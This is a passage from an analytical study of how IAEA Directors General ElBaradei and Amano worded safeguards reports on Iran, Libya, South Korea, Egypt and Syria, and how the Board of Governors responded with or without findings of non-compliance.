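| Legal character | "breaches of its obligation to comply" | "breaches of its obligations to comply" |
| Gravity | "serious concerns" | Strongly deplores the failures and breaches |
| Iran's cooperation | Credit for promising full cooperation and accepting an additional protocol | Welcomes Iran's "offer of active cooperation and openness" |
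| Next step | Some time before the agency can conclude that the programme is exclusively peaceful | An immediate meeting if "further serious failures" come to light |

The Board's resolution took the nouns "failures" and "breaches" from ElBaradei and added the verb "deplores". Nakamura and du Preez, in *Iran and the IAEA*, described the resolution as one last chance for Iran to disclose everything. If serious new failures emerged, the Board would meet at once and consider all its options. ElBaradei told reporters that this sent Tehran a "serious and ominous message", and that a number of governors had made clear that the options included the Security Council. DW's correspondent noted that the text fell short of the explicit threat Washington had wanted. Brill had attacked the Secretariat's report but was satisfied with a resolution that used its terms. Shelby, in *United States Welcomes IAEA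 Resolution on Iran*, quotes him as saying that by deploring "failures and breaches" the Board had rejected "denial, delay, and deception".

Findlay takes the copying as proof that, as ElBaradei feared, the Board would repeat whatever term the Secretariat used. The sequence fits, but the EU3's position also explains the Board's restraint. They had offered Iran a way to avoid the Security Council only a month earlier, so they would have preferred "breaches" whatever ElBaradei wrote, and no American text could pass by consensus without them. His choice did make their position easier to defend. Had he reported non-compliance, they would have had to persuade the Board to reject its own inspectorate's conclusion, or else accept it and explain why the case should not go to the Council.

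### The lawyers' advice

With governments divided over Iran, ElBaradei asked the agency's legal office whether he had to use the word "non-compliance", as Blix had in all three of his cases. The lawyers reviewed the Statute, the successive types of safeguards agreement and the three earlier cases. They concluded that he could choose whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and whether to use the word. Findlay reports that they also concluded that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

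The lawyers' advice on vocabulary is easy to defend, because Article XII.C doesn't prescribe what the Director General must call a violation. It is harder to see how he could choose whether to report, because the Statute uses "shall" for his part in reporting. The lawyers would have to argue that someone must first judge whether an irregularity amounts to non-compliance, and that this judgment belongs to the Director General. The question did not arise in practice with Iran, because ElBaradei did report it.

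The written note that survives, an informal Secretariat paper, is dated 28 November 2003, eighteen days after the report and two days after the resolution. Findlay's account implies that ElBaradei had the advice before he signed the report, in which case the lawyers wrote it down only afterwards. Most of the note concerns the Board. According to the note, the governors do not have to determine non-compliance before they act, because there may be cases where the agency cannot prove it "but where a suspicion remained". They can instead find that the agency is unable to verify the absence of diversion, either because diversion took place or because the state did something else, such as refusing access or failing to declare material. Even after a finding of non-compliance, the Board may decide for itself whether to go to the Security Council.

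If "breach" and "non-compliance" mean the same, then ElBaradei had in law reported non-compliance on 10 November without using the word. By the same reasoning, the Board had already acknowledged non-compliance when it deplored Iran's "breaches" on 26 November. And since a failure to declare material could by itself support a finding under paragraph 19, the failures ElBaradei listed gave the governors grounds for one, whatever he called them. Few governors probably saw it that way, because the Secretariat did not share its legal conclusion with the Board. They argued over the wording without knowing that the agency's lawyers attached no legal significance to it.

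### Washington, the Europeans and Tehran

The word "non-compliance" mattered because the American government believed that if the Director General reported it, the Board would find it too, and the Statute would then require the Board to inform the Security Council. Bolton wrote in his memoirs that he hoped for a report to the Council in June 2003 or, failing that, in September. He doubted that the Council would do much, but thought Washington could at least "check the IAEA/UN box" and then do whatever was necessary to stop Iran. Oddly, he does not mention asking the agency to use the word.

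The EU3 wanted the case kept in Vienna, where it could serve as an incentive in their negotiations. Heinonen told Findlay that certain member states, which he did not name, pressed the Secretariat to leave the word out of the Iran report. Iran could threaten to stop cooperating. According to ElBaradei, its officials believed that cooperation, including the additional protocol, would protect them from the Security Council. He feared that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had just done, if the Board pressed it too hard.

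ElBaradei wrote in his memoirs that he had "long been careful to avoid using the word non-compliance" and had chosen synonyms such as "breach" or "violation" "so as not to prejudice the Board". He also maintained that his expression was the tougher one, which Findlay finds implausible. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and the first is odd by itself, because a synonym should prejudice the Board as much as the original. "Non-compliance" differed in that governors associated it with an obligation to go to the Security Council, so by avoiding the word he was protecting the Board from that consequence rather than from his opinion.

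People sympathetic to ElBaradei say he intended this. His reports and those of Blix, who led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons in Iraq, had failed to prevent the invasion, and ElBaradei felt that failure deeply. By this account, he wanted to leave time for diplomacy, including his own, and to avoid hasty action by the Council or a military attack by the United States or Israel.

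Findlay suggests motives that would apply to any Director General. If he accuses a state outright and the Board does not support him, the agency loses credibility. In November 2003, with Western governments split, ElBaradei could not count on a majority. Once the Security Council has a case, the agency also gets more demands for reports and inspections, often without more money. A Director General therefore has an interest in keeping the case with the agency, whatever he thinks of the state concerned.

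### Whether avoiding the word was political

Australia gave governors an informal paper on non-compliance at the meeting of 26 November 2003. It argued that the Secretariat, by declining to use that term, had let political judgments intrude on what should have been a technical recommendation. The international commission on non-proliferation and disarmament repeated the charge in 2009. It added that the agency had required more than its own safeguards agreements do, since under those agreements an inability to verify is enough for a finding of non-compliance. Bolton's complaint was cruder, and he did not distinguish between the Secretariat and the Board, which exasperated the American ambassador in Vienna.

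Findlay argues the opposite. The Secretariat avoided a decision that others would have seen as political whichever way it went, by describing what Iran had done and staying out of a dispute over what counts as non-compliance. He approves of the practice that began in 2003 because the Board has the authority to decide. He also disputes the commission's second point, since the Board has never demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt.

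This reply justifies the choice of noun. Iran could have dismissed a declaration of non-compliance as the act of a biased official, but it could hardly contest a list of undeclared experiments and imports, many of which it had itself admitted. A report that used "breaches" still gave governors everything they needed to vote. The reply does not justify the sentence about weapons. Neither the Statute nor the agreement made Iran's intentions a test of compliance, so a Secretariat that wished to keep to technical description had no reason to tell the Board what the evidence did not show about them. By including that sentence, ElBaradei took a side in the political argument.

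His later conduct is also evidence against the explanation that he wanted only to leave the Board free to decide. Peter Jenkins, the British governor at the time, wrote that in the weeks before the vote of September 2005 ElBaradei "made no secret of his self-assigned mission" to save the member states from a step he opposed. Jenkins thought it likely, though impossible to prove, that more states would have voted for the finding if ElBaradei had not argued against it in private. ElBaradei does not mention such efforts in his memoirs. Findlay doubts that they changed any votes, because Iran's diplomacy and the solidarity of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, would have had more influence. But even if ElBaradei's lobbying changed no votes, it shows that he had an opinion on the question he said he was leaving to others.

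### Two years of progress and concern

The 2004 reports alternated between praise and complaint. On 24 February ElBaradei credited Iran with cooperating in some areas, but called it "a matter of serious concern" that Iran had omitted details of its research on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran presented the report as favourable and asked him to take its case off the Board's agenda. The European Union supported the request as a way to encourage Iran, while the United States adamantly opposed it. ElBaradei told all of them that the case should stay on the agenda until the agency had resolved every question.

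Negotiations on the resolution that followed in March divided the Western governors. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted strong language, while the EU3, who usually wrote the first draft, preferred "not to upset the applecart". The American and Iranian governments both reportedly sent ElBaradei private messages asking him to help with the wording. In the end, he wrote, everyone accepted a text that pleased both governments. If so, his role that month went beyond reporting to the Board, because he also helped shape its response.

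In June 2004 ElBaradei recorded "good progress" on some questions and listed others as "still outstanding". The Board deplored Iran's lack of "full, timely, and proactive cooperation", again without mentioning non-compliance. Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges, and the declaration of October 2003 collapsed. In September the Board announced that it would decide in November whether further steps were appropriate. Nima Gerami and Goldschmidt, in their 2012 history of the case, read this as an implicit threat to find Iran in non-compliance.

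The day before ElBaradei's November report went out, Iran reached a new accord with the Europeans, the Paris Agreement, and so avoided being reported to the Security Council. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing again, this time with a careful definition of what the suspension covered, on condition that the EU3 would not support reporting it to the Council. In his report, ElBaradei found "good progress" in Iran's correction of its breaches and proposed to follow them up as a routine matter. The Board welcomed the agreement. The United States set out its objections in a nine-page statement.

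In the first half of 2005, for the first time in two years, ElBaradei sent the Board no written reports on Iran. He apparently decided, with the EU3's support, that oral reports would do, and Goldschmidt briefed the governors in March and June. Findlay presumes that ElBaradei wanted to let the Paris Agreement take effect without interference from the Board. Withholding written reports was probably a greater use of reporting discretion than any choice of adjective, because the governors had little basis for a resolution without a new document.

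The agreement broke down after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was elected president in June 2005. His government removed the agency's seals and resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. In August the Board urged Iran to reverse the decision and asked ElBaradei for a complete report by 3 September.

### The finding of September 2005

ElBaradei delivered his report on 2 September 2005. In 13 pages he listed the occasions when Iran had failed to report, declare or cooperate, and those when it had done these things. After two and a half years of intensive inspections, he wrote, the agency was "not yet in a position to clarify some important outstanding issues", and full transparency by Iran was "indispensable and overdue". He asked for access to people, documents and military workshops beyond what Iran's agreements required. But he placed the "many breaches" in the period before October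 2003 and did not say that Iran was in breach when he wrote. Findlay found nothing in the report that looked like a trigger for Security Council involvement.

The EU3 had nevertheless lost patience. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States supported their draft, which would have reported Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia objected that the agency could resolve the case itself, so the EU3 removed the referral. On 24 September 2005 the Board adopted the amended text by 22 votes to one, with Venezuela against and 12 abstentions.

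The governors wrote that Iran's "many failures and breaches" of the agreement "constitute non-compliance in the context of Article XII.C". They took the two nouns that ElBaradei used in November 2003 and added the legal conclusion he had left out. They also declared that Iran's activities raised questions within the competence of the Security Council, but they did not ask the Director General to inform the Council. They urged Iran to suspend enrichment again, be more transparent than it was legally required to be, and return to talks with the Europeans.

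Most of the conduct that the Board judged had been in its files for almost two years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance only after Iran had elected a new government and broken its bargain with the EU3, which had protected it until then. ElBaradei's vocabulary may have helped to delay the finding by giving the Europeans respectable language for a compromise, but it could not prevent the finding once they changed sides. The Board did not need him to use the word "non-compliance" first. He later wrote that the term made eventual "referral" to the Security Council "a certainty".

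Spies thinks the Board went too far. He accepts that Iran concealed nuclear activities for 18 years and breached its obligations, but argues that these breaches did not meet the criteria in the Statute and the safeguards agreement for reporting a state to the Security Council. His objection is strongest if the Council's role is to deal with diversion to weapons, which nobody had shown. It is weaker if the Board may act on a failure to declare material, as the agency's lawyers had advised, or if one reads Article XII.C literally, as covering any non-compliance.

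ElBaradei still did not use the Board's word. His next report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), submitted on 18 November, referred to the measures the Board had requested but not to its finding. It was only five pages long, but it reported that Iran had disclosed a 15-page document on casting and machining enriched uranium metal into hemispheres. In a briefing the following January, Heinonen linked the document to making nuclear weapon components.

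### Why some sources date the finding to 2006

In November 2005 the Board held back again, because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil. Iran rejected the idea, and in January 2006 it began to remove the agency's seals from centrifuge equipment at Natanz and elsewhere. Heinonen, who had replaced Goldschmidt as head of safeguards, briefed the governors on 31 January. On 4 February, at a special session, they passed a resolution asking the Director General to report the case to the Security Council. Twenty-seven governors voted in favour, three voted against (Cuba, Syria and Venezuela), and five abstained.

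The file that the UN (2006) circulated to the Security Council included Heinonen's briefing, earlier Board resolutions and an extract from the record of the Board's June 2003 meeting. From these, the Council could see how the wording had changed from "past failures" to "non-compliance". It issued a statement in March and imposed sanctions in December. The sanctions resolution did not use the word "non-compliance" either.

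Some accounts mention only this second step. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, introduces the case with the Board's report to the Security Council in February 2006, after more than three years of investigation. Gerami and Goldschmidt put the years 2002 to 2006 in the title of their study of the decision to find Iran in non-compliance. Merging the two dates is understandable if one reads Article XII.C literally, since the Statute treats finding and reporting as one continuous act and the Board had never before left months between them. But according to Findlay, the governors neither repeated the word "non-compliance" in February 2006 nor cited Article XII.C. The Board made the finding on 24 September 2005 and reported it in 2006.

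## Libya, South Korea and Egypt, 2004 to 2005: similar words, different outcomes

While the Iran case was open, ElBaradei also reported undeclared nuclear work in Libya in February 2004, South Korea in November 2004 and Egypt in February 2005. He avoided the term "non-compliance" in these reports, as he had with Iran, where he wrote of "breaches" instead. The Board found Libya in non-compliance but made no finding on South Korea or Egypt. ElBaradei wrote all three reports within a year and with the same legal advice, so they can be compared more fairly than cases years apart. The comparison is still rough, because the three states had done very different things and part of the Board's membership changes every autumn.

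### Libya: a finding without a penalty

On 19 December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. American and British specialists had already toured more than ten Libyan sites without telling the IAEA. Their governments planned to ship sensitive equipment to the United States without IAEA involvement, but according to Findlay, Libya insisted that the agency take part. ElBaradei warned Jenkins, the British governor, that if the removal went ahead he would tell the Board he could no longer do his job because of British and American interference. In January 2004 Bolton agreed that inspectors could finish their measurements and sampling first. ElBaradei could therefore base his report on evidence his own staff had checked.

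Libyan officials had told the Director General that their country had worked on enriching uranium for more than a decade and had obtained documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Dawn's *Libya produced plutonium* (2004) reported that Libya had also imported enriched uranium and secretly produced a little plutonium. A clandestine supplier had sold Libya uranium compounds, including two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride whose origin the agency had still not established in 2008.

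In his report of 20 February 2004, ElBaradei listed Libya's failures to declare material and activities, and concluded that it had for an extended time been "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. He also publicly praised Libya as "very forthcoming", as UN News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation* (2004). A Western diplomat told Dawn that the Board might now report Libya to the Security Council but would probably not ask for sanctions.

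The Board adopted a resolution on Libya on 10 March 2004, and *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2004) forwarded it to the Security Council. In the preamble, the Board noted "with concern" that Libya had been in breach, repeating ElBaradei's phrase almost word for word. In the operative part, it found under Article XII.C that the "past failures" he had identified "constituted non-compliance". It asked him to report the matter "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting the failures.

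The Board had informed the Council on the same terms about Romania in 1992. Findlay explains that Libya, remembering Iraq, wanted assurance that no Council member would use the report to justify military action. Other governments hoped that treating Libya gently would encourage Iran to cooperate. The Board cannot tell the Council what to do with a report, but the Council's five permanent members also sit on the Board and must at least have gone along with this. On 22 April the Council's president welcomed Libya's decision on behalf of its members.

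### South Korea: 200 milligrams of uranium

South Korea also came forward, but did not disclose everything at once. On 23 August 2004, in its first declaration under a new additional protocol, it told the agency that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium in 2000. They had vaporised uranium metal and used lasers to separate out uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

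ElBaradei gave the amounts in his report of 11 November 2004, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*. The experiments used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 per cent and the highest 77 per cent, while weapon-grade uranium is usually around 90 per cent. The natural uranium came from a stock of about 154 kilograms of uranium metal that South Korean scientists had made in the 1980s without declaring it. In 1982 other scientists had dissolved a small fuel assembly from a research reactor in Seoul to separate its plutonium. The assembly contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, but South Korea estimated that the resulting solution held less than 40 milligrams.

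The agency had suspected the plutonium work for years. In November 1997 inspectors found two particles that suggested it in samples from the reactor site. South Korea did not acknowledge any separation when they asked about it in 1999, and admitted it only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the first. In its inventory list of May 1982, South Korea recorded the assembly as being in the reactor core when the scientists were already dissolving it. It later reported the assembly as unirradiated waste.

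In December 2002 and April 2003, South Korea also refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre, and maintained that the research there involved no nuclear material. The agency had requested the visits as a "transparency measure", so South Korea was probably within its rights to refuse, but its claim about the research was untrue.

ElBaradei had told the Board on 13 September, while inspections were still under way, that the unreported work was "a matter of serious concern". He repeated the phrase in his November report and listed four groups of "failures" to report material, activities or the design of facilities. He did not use the word "breach", and his list left out the refused visits and the denials, although he described them earlier in the report. He added that the quantities had "not been significant" and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued.

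On 26 November the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, read out an agreed conclusion, which the IAEA (2004) published. The Board "shared the Director General's view" that South Korea's failure to report was "of serious concern". It also repeated his remarks about small quantities and discontinued experiments, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The governors adopted no resolution, and their conclusion did not mention Article XII.C.

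### Egypt: the same formula without "serious"

Safeguards staff opened the Egyptian case after noticing undeclared materials and experiments in scientific papers by members of Egypt's own Atomic Energy Authority. ElBaradei sent the Board his only report on it on 14 February 2005. Goldschmidt lists the main items in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*: 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds, and unused fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories.

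These experiments resembled the first steps towards separating material for a weapon, but Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, noted that Egypt had no enrichment or reprocessing plant and had made little progress in pursuing a weapons option in the 1960s. Inspectors found traces of plutonium in shielded cells, which Egypt attributed to contamination. The government said that it and the agency had held "differing interpretations" of Egypt's obligations.

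ElBaradei wrote that Egypt's "repeated failures" to report were "a matter of concern", without the "serious" he had used for South Korea. He noted that the amounts of material were small and that the scientists had published their work. ElBaradei is Egyptian and had served as an Egyptian diplomat, so the milder wording was bound to attract notice, although the case was also less serious. An AFP report in Arab News (2005) said that the agency had found Egypt "guilty" of repeated failures while playing down any link to a weapons programme.

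The Board again settled for a summary by its chair and, unlike in South Korea's case, did not release the report. Heinonen told Findlay that Goldschmidt had been keen to accuse Egypt of non-compliance. But Goldschmidt (2005), in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*, told the governors on 1 March that he had "nothing to add" to the report on Egypt. If Heinonen is right, the official in charge of the inspectors disagreed with the report's wording but did not tell the Board.

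### What the words can and cannot explain

| State | Most serious undeclared work | ElBaradei's words | The Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Enrichment programme, with weapon design documents | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Notes the breach "with concern", finds non-compliance, informs the Security Council |
| South Korea | Uranium enriched to as much as 77 per cent; plutonium experiment | "failures", "a matter of serious concern" | Shares the "serious concern"; no finding |
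| Egypt | Irradiated uranium and thorium, dissolved in undeclared laboratories | "repeated failures", "a matter of concern" | Chair's summary; no finding |

The Board found Libya in non-compliance after ElBaradei wrote "breach", and made no such finding for South Korea or Egypt, where he wrote only "failures". His choice of noun appears to predict the result in these three cases, but not in Iran's. He had used almost the same sentence about Iran in November 2003 as about Libya, but the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. The Board also did not need the word "breach" to make a finding. In the operative part of the Libya resolution it declared "failures" to be non-compliance, and it could have done the same with the failures he listed for South Korea and Egypt.

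The phrase "serious concern" does not predict whether the Board will find a state in non-compliance. The Board applied it to South Korea, which it did not find in non-compliance, and expressed only "concern" about Libya, which it did find in non-compliance. Because the phrase has no legal consequence, governors who wanted to criticise South Korea and those who wanted to protect it could both accept it.

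ElBaradei probably did use an equivalent of "non-compliance" for South Korea, although Findlay says he used neither the term nor any equivalent. ElBaradei wrote that South Korea had failed to report its work "in accordance with its obligations", and his lawyers had advised a year earlier that "failure to comply" and "non-compliance" meant the same. In its public safeguards statement for 2004, the Secretariat described Iran, Libya and South Korea together, without naming them, as states with past nuclear activities "of varying significance which they had failed to report". ElBaradei evidently thought of South Korea's conduct as a lesser degree of non-compliance, since he later wrote in his memoirs that the Korean outcome confirmed the Secretariat's view of when "various degrees of non-compliance" should go to the Security Council.

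The wording may still have made it easier for the Board to do nothing. On Libya, a governor who wanted a finding only had to replace "breach of its obligation to comply" with the Statute's term. On South Korea, a governor would have had to argue for going further than a Director General who had just called the quantities insignificant. Almost everything in the chair's conclusion, including the reasons for leniency, came from the last paragraphs of the Director General's report.

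### Gravity, and the defence of weak controls

Libya's conduct was the gravest, since it had admitted to a weapons programme. Goldschmidt accepts that nothing indicated military involvement in South Korea or Egypt. This difference explains the outcomes better than the quantity of material does, since Romania's 100 milligrams of plutonium had counted as non-compliance in 1992. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* also compares Egypt with Iran, which had used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges at the Kalaye workshop, and the Board had not treated that as trivial.

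Goldschmidt considers both South Korea and Egypt clear cases of non-compliance, because they had used undeclared material in sensitive work over many years. He argues that publishing an experiment does not excuse a state from declaring it, because otherwise any government with a secret programme could publish an article and later claim that failing to declare the work was a minor oversight.

Carlson thinks a failure to declare raises a presumption of diversion, which the state can overcome. In his view, the Board should ask whether the failure could indicate diversion or has a more ordinary cause. In South Korea and Egypt he sees poor training, regulators without enough independence and a weak safeguards culture. The Board could therefore, on his account, treat the breaches as very serious and still be satisfied that neither state had diverted material to weapons.

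There is evidence of weak controls in both countries. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the South Korean research institute did not tell its ministry about the laser experiment until late June 2004. South Korea told inspectors that only the research institute's president had authorised the work, which involved some 14 scientists. Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in the country. But the Nautilus Institute also thinks the South Korean scientists expected to get away with hiding so small an amount. If so, weak controls would explain why the government did not know, but the scientists were still concealing the work. The IAEA also had to take the government's word that it had been unaware.

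ElBaradei's February 2005 report did not mention the Egyptian authority's lack of power. Goldschmidt criticised the omission in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), calling the lack of power "an explanation but not an excuse". Including it would have supported Egypt's claim of innocent confusion, but would also have shown the governors that no Egyptian official could vouch for all of the country's nuclear material, which bears directly on whether the agency could rule out diversion.

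Carlson's explanation is more convincing in hindsight than it would have been at the time. When the Board discussed South Korea in November 2004, inspectors were still checking whether the country's declarations were complete, and the Secretariat did not conclude that all of its nuclear material was in peaceful use until the report for 2007. The Board could reasonably wait, since paragraph 19 entitles a state to offer reassurance first, but it should then have returned to the question. Its conclusion on South Korea asked ElBaradei only to report "as appropriate", and he sent the Board no second special report on either South Korea or Egypt.

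In 2007 inspectors detected particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt, which the Secretariat did not promptly report to the Board. The agency's head of external relations mentioned them in a speech, and Egypt complained to ElBaradei of "either a lack of professional competence or ill intention". In its annual safeguards report for 2008 the Secretariat declared the issues of 2005 "no longer outstanding" but, as Goldschmidt pointed out for the Carnegie Endowment, did not explain how Egypt had resolved them.

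### Whether South Korea was spared as an ally

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) calls the outcome for South Korea "what amounted to a free pass". It quotes David Albright, an American analyst of nuclear programmes, who argued that uranium so close to bomb-grade meant that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons". It also says that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report. If they did, they failed, because he published the 77 per cent figure. His report does not show whether such pressure softened his wording, since he had settled on "serious concern" by mid-September and did not change it.

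American officials disagreed about how to treat South Korea, an ally. Findlay writes that the State Department's Korea desk did not want South Korea treated like Iran, particularly while Washington was dealing with North Korea. Bolton suggested that referring the case to the Security Council could show that South Korea was not seeking nuclear weapons, though some suspected him of preparing the way for Iran's referral. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against a referral. At the November meeting, the American ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting to the Council, though the United States had argued that Iran should be reported automatically.

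Goldschmidt agrees that politics played a dominant part, but in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* he describes considerations beyond friendship with Washington. South Korea was taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, where a finding of non-compliance would have embarrassed it. The Board had also not yet found Iran in non-compliance, although Iran's violations were much more severe. Three days after closing the discussion of South Korea, the governors adopted a resolution on Iran that again made no finding, so they could hardly have condemned South Korea over 200 milligrams of uranium. Goldschmidt thinks the Board then spared Egypt partly because it had spared South Korea, and partly to avoid putting Egypt in the same category as Iran.

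Cooperation does not explain which states the Board found in non-compliance. Libya opened its sites and volunteered information, and the Board still found it in non-compliance. Its cooperation did soften the consequences. The finding did Libya little harm, because it had already confessed in public and the governments that might have punished it had helped to arrange the confession. In April 2004 the United States stopped applying its Iran and Libya sanctions law to Libya, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. A finding would have hurt South Korea more, since it would have placed the country alongside North Korea, whose weapons programme Seoul was trying to end.

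Goldschmidt took Libya's treatment as proof that the Board could have been consistent without being harsh. He proposed that it retrospectively find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance and inform the Council on the same terms. He also proposed that every later special report on a state count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General stated otherwise, so that the choice between "breach" and "failure" would no longer matter. He foresaw the objection that the Secretariat might then avoid special reports and hide awkward cases in its annual report, and answered that it would not risk its credibility by covering up a problem. The delay in reporting Egypt's uranium particles, which he complained about a few months later, weakens that answer.

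The Board did not go back to either the South Korean or the Egyptian case. In 2022 Carlson listed six states that the agency had reported for non-compliance, and neither country was among them. By then Iran had long been citing the agency's uneven treatment of such cases in its defence.

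## Syria and Iran under Amano, 2009 to 2015: stating likelihood

The governments that ElBaradei reported between 2003 and 2005 had admitted most of what they did, so his main task was to choose a word for it. Syria, by contrast, denied that a building Israel bombed in September 2007 had been a nuclear reactor, and it cleared away the ruins before inspectors arrived. The Director General therefore had to judge how likely it was that a violation had taken place. ElBaradei never took a position on this. His successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, took office in December 2009 and wrote in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Amano faced a similar problem over Iran, which said that the documents other governments had given the agency about work on a nuclear warhead were forged.

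### What ElBaradei wrote about Dair Alzour

In April 2008 the agency received information that the building, at a site called Dair Alzour near the Euphrates, had been an unfinished reactor with no nuclear material in it yet. North Korea had allegedly helped to build it, and it was said to be the same gas-cooled, graphite-moderated type as the reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors visited the site on 23 June 2008. Syria let them enter every remaining building and take samples, but gave them no documents. Its officials said the site was military and the area lacked the reliable electricity, trained people and treated water that a reactor would need.

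ElBaradei first reported on Syria in writing on 19 November 2008, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*. He wrote that a structure inside the building appeared similar in size and layout to the shield around a reactor core. The pumps on the site could have cooled a reactor of the alleged size, 25 megawatts of heat. The samples contained chemically processed uranium particles. ElBaradei concluded that a non-nuclear purpose "cannot be excluded", but that the building's features and its supply of cooling water were "similar to what may be found in connection with a reactor site".

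He had described a resemblance without stating a likelihood, so readers made their own judgments. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the investigators had found no conclusive evidence of a reactor but had not cleared Syria either. AFP's *Syria dismisses nuclear allegations* quotes the American envoy, Gregory Schulte, as saying that the report "reinforces the assessment of my government". American diplomats were blunter in private. A leaked cable, reproduced in Scoop's *IAEA/SYRIA* (2008), has "multiple smoking guns" in its subject line, although its text refers only to "a compelling case" for further investigation and for a Board resolution to support it.

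Over the next year ElBaradei ruled out more of Syria's account but did not draw a conclusion about the building. Syria maintained that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. In his February 2009 report he called this "a low probability", because the composition and shape of the particles did not fit uranium munitions. He was evidently willing to state a likelihood about the particles, but in his next report, in June 2009, he wrote that what Syria had provided did not enable the agency "to determine the nature of the facility". In November 2009, in his last report on Syria, he recorded "essentially, no progress".

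ElBaradei also blamed other governments. In 2008 he had complained that Israel's "unilateral use of force", and the late arrival of information about the building, had severely hampered the agency. When he asked Israel what its missiles contained, it replied that it could not be the source of the particles found "on the site of the nuclear reactor", but did not give the details he requested. His complaint was justified, because the raid had destroyed the best evidence. But the complaint also gave him a reason to postpone a judgment while Israel and Syria kept silent, and neither had much incentive to speak.

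### "Very likely"

Amano kept ElBaradei's formula for about a year. In his first report on Syria, in February 2010, he repeated that a non-nuclear purpose could not be excluded, and he did so again in a report late that year. According to Arab News' *Syrian nuclear activity at bombed site suspected*, analysts already saw a departure from ElBaradei when Amano pressed Syria to adopt an additional protocol.

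In November 2010 Amano wrote to Syria's foreign minister to ask for prompt access. The minister replied in February 2011 that Syria's atomic energy commission would keep working with the agency, but Syria still did not discuss the destroyed building. On 24 May Amano issued the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), in which he concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and "should have been declared by Syria". "Very likely" is the highest grade on the Department of Safeguards' scale.

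| Evidence | ElBaradei, 2008 to 2009 | Amano, May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Large enough for a reactor; a structure similar to a reactor's shield | Comparable in dimensions to the Yongbyon reactor; images show features that match a central hall, a shield, heat exchangers and a fuel pond |
| Cooling water | Pumps adequate for 25 megawatts | The same; Syria connected the pumps to the water treatment plant they supposedly served only after the bombing |
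| Electricity | Enough to run the pumps | Buried high-voltage equipment, "possibly sufficient" for a reactor |
| Uranium particles | Low probability that they came from missiles | The same, and low probability that the wind carried them there |
| Other particles | None mentioned in 2008 | Graphite and stainless steel, neither conclusive |
| Syria's account | Not enough information to judge it | Unlikely that the site was for assembling, storing or launching missiles |

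Nobody from the agency had been back to Dair Alzour since June 2008, so it had no new samples. The imagery also dated from before the bombing or the weeks after it, although the agency had added a radar image that it bought itself. Amano's staff used this material to test Syria's account in more detail. They worked out, for example, that the core would have had 843 fuel channels, and pointed out that a missile building would not have needed so much river water.

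Amano was also more willing to reach a conclusion from incomplete evidence. ElBaradei had repeatedly told the Board that his staff needed Syria's documents and further visits to complete their assessment. In a footnote to the words "nuclear reactor", Amano recalled that the agency had long accepted that "absolute proof" of compliance or non-compliance was impossible, and that it had to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. He explained, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, that Syria had received "ample time" to cooperate and that the agency now had enough information. He called the conclusion the agency's "best assessment" and presented the decision to announce it as his own.

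The change to "likely" was due more to Amano's view that Syria's silence was no longer a reason to wait than to any new fact. By February 2009, ElBaradei's reports already included the building's resemblance to a reactor, the water supply and the improbability of Syria's explanation for the uranium. If a finding needs only the balance of probabilities, as Carlson argues, ElBaradei could probably have written "likely" before he left office. But the agency had not yet published any assessment of the missile story, and Syria was entitled to a reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. By 2011 Syria had let almost three years pass without using that opportunity, and the agency's extra analysis had made Amano's conclusion safer.

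Amano used weaker language about other issues in Syria. He wrote that the agency was "unable to provide any assessment" of three other sites allegedly connected with Dair Alzour. Inspectors had also found undeclared uranium particles at a small research reactor in Damascus. Syria first blamed reference materials and a transport container, then admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. After Syria let inspectors visit the plant that supplied the raw material, Amano accepted its new account as "not inconsistent with" the agency's findings and returned the matter to routine inspection. He did not call the experiments a "failure" or a "breach", although ElBaradei had reported South Korea and Egypt for "failures" over unreported experiments.

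Some readers went beyond Amano's words. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, correctly noted that the IAEA had explicitly supported the American claim about the site for the first time. But in its heading, it wrote that Syria "was probably building a nuclear weapon". Amano had written about a reactor and had not addressed its purpose.

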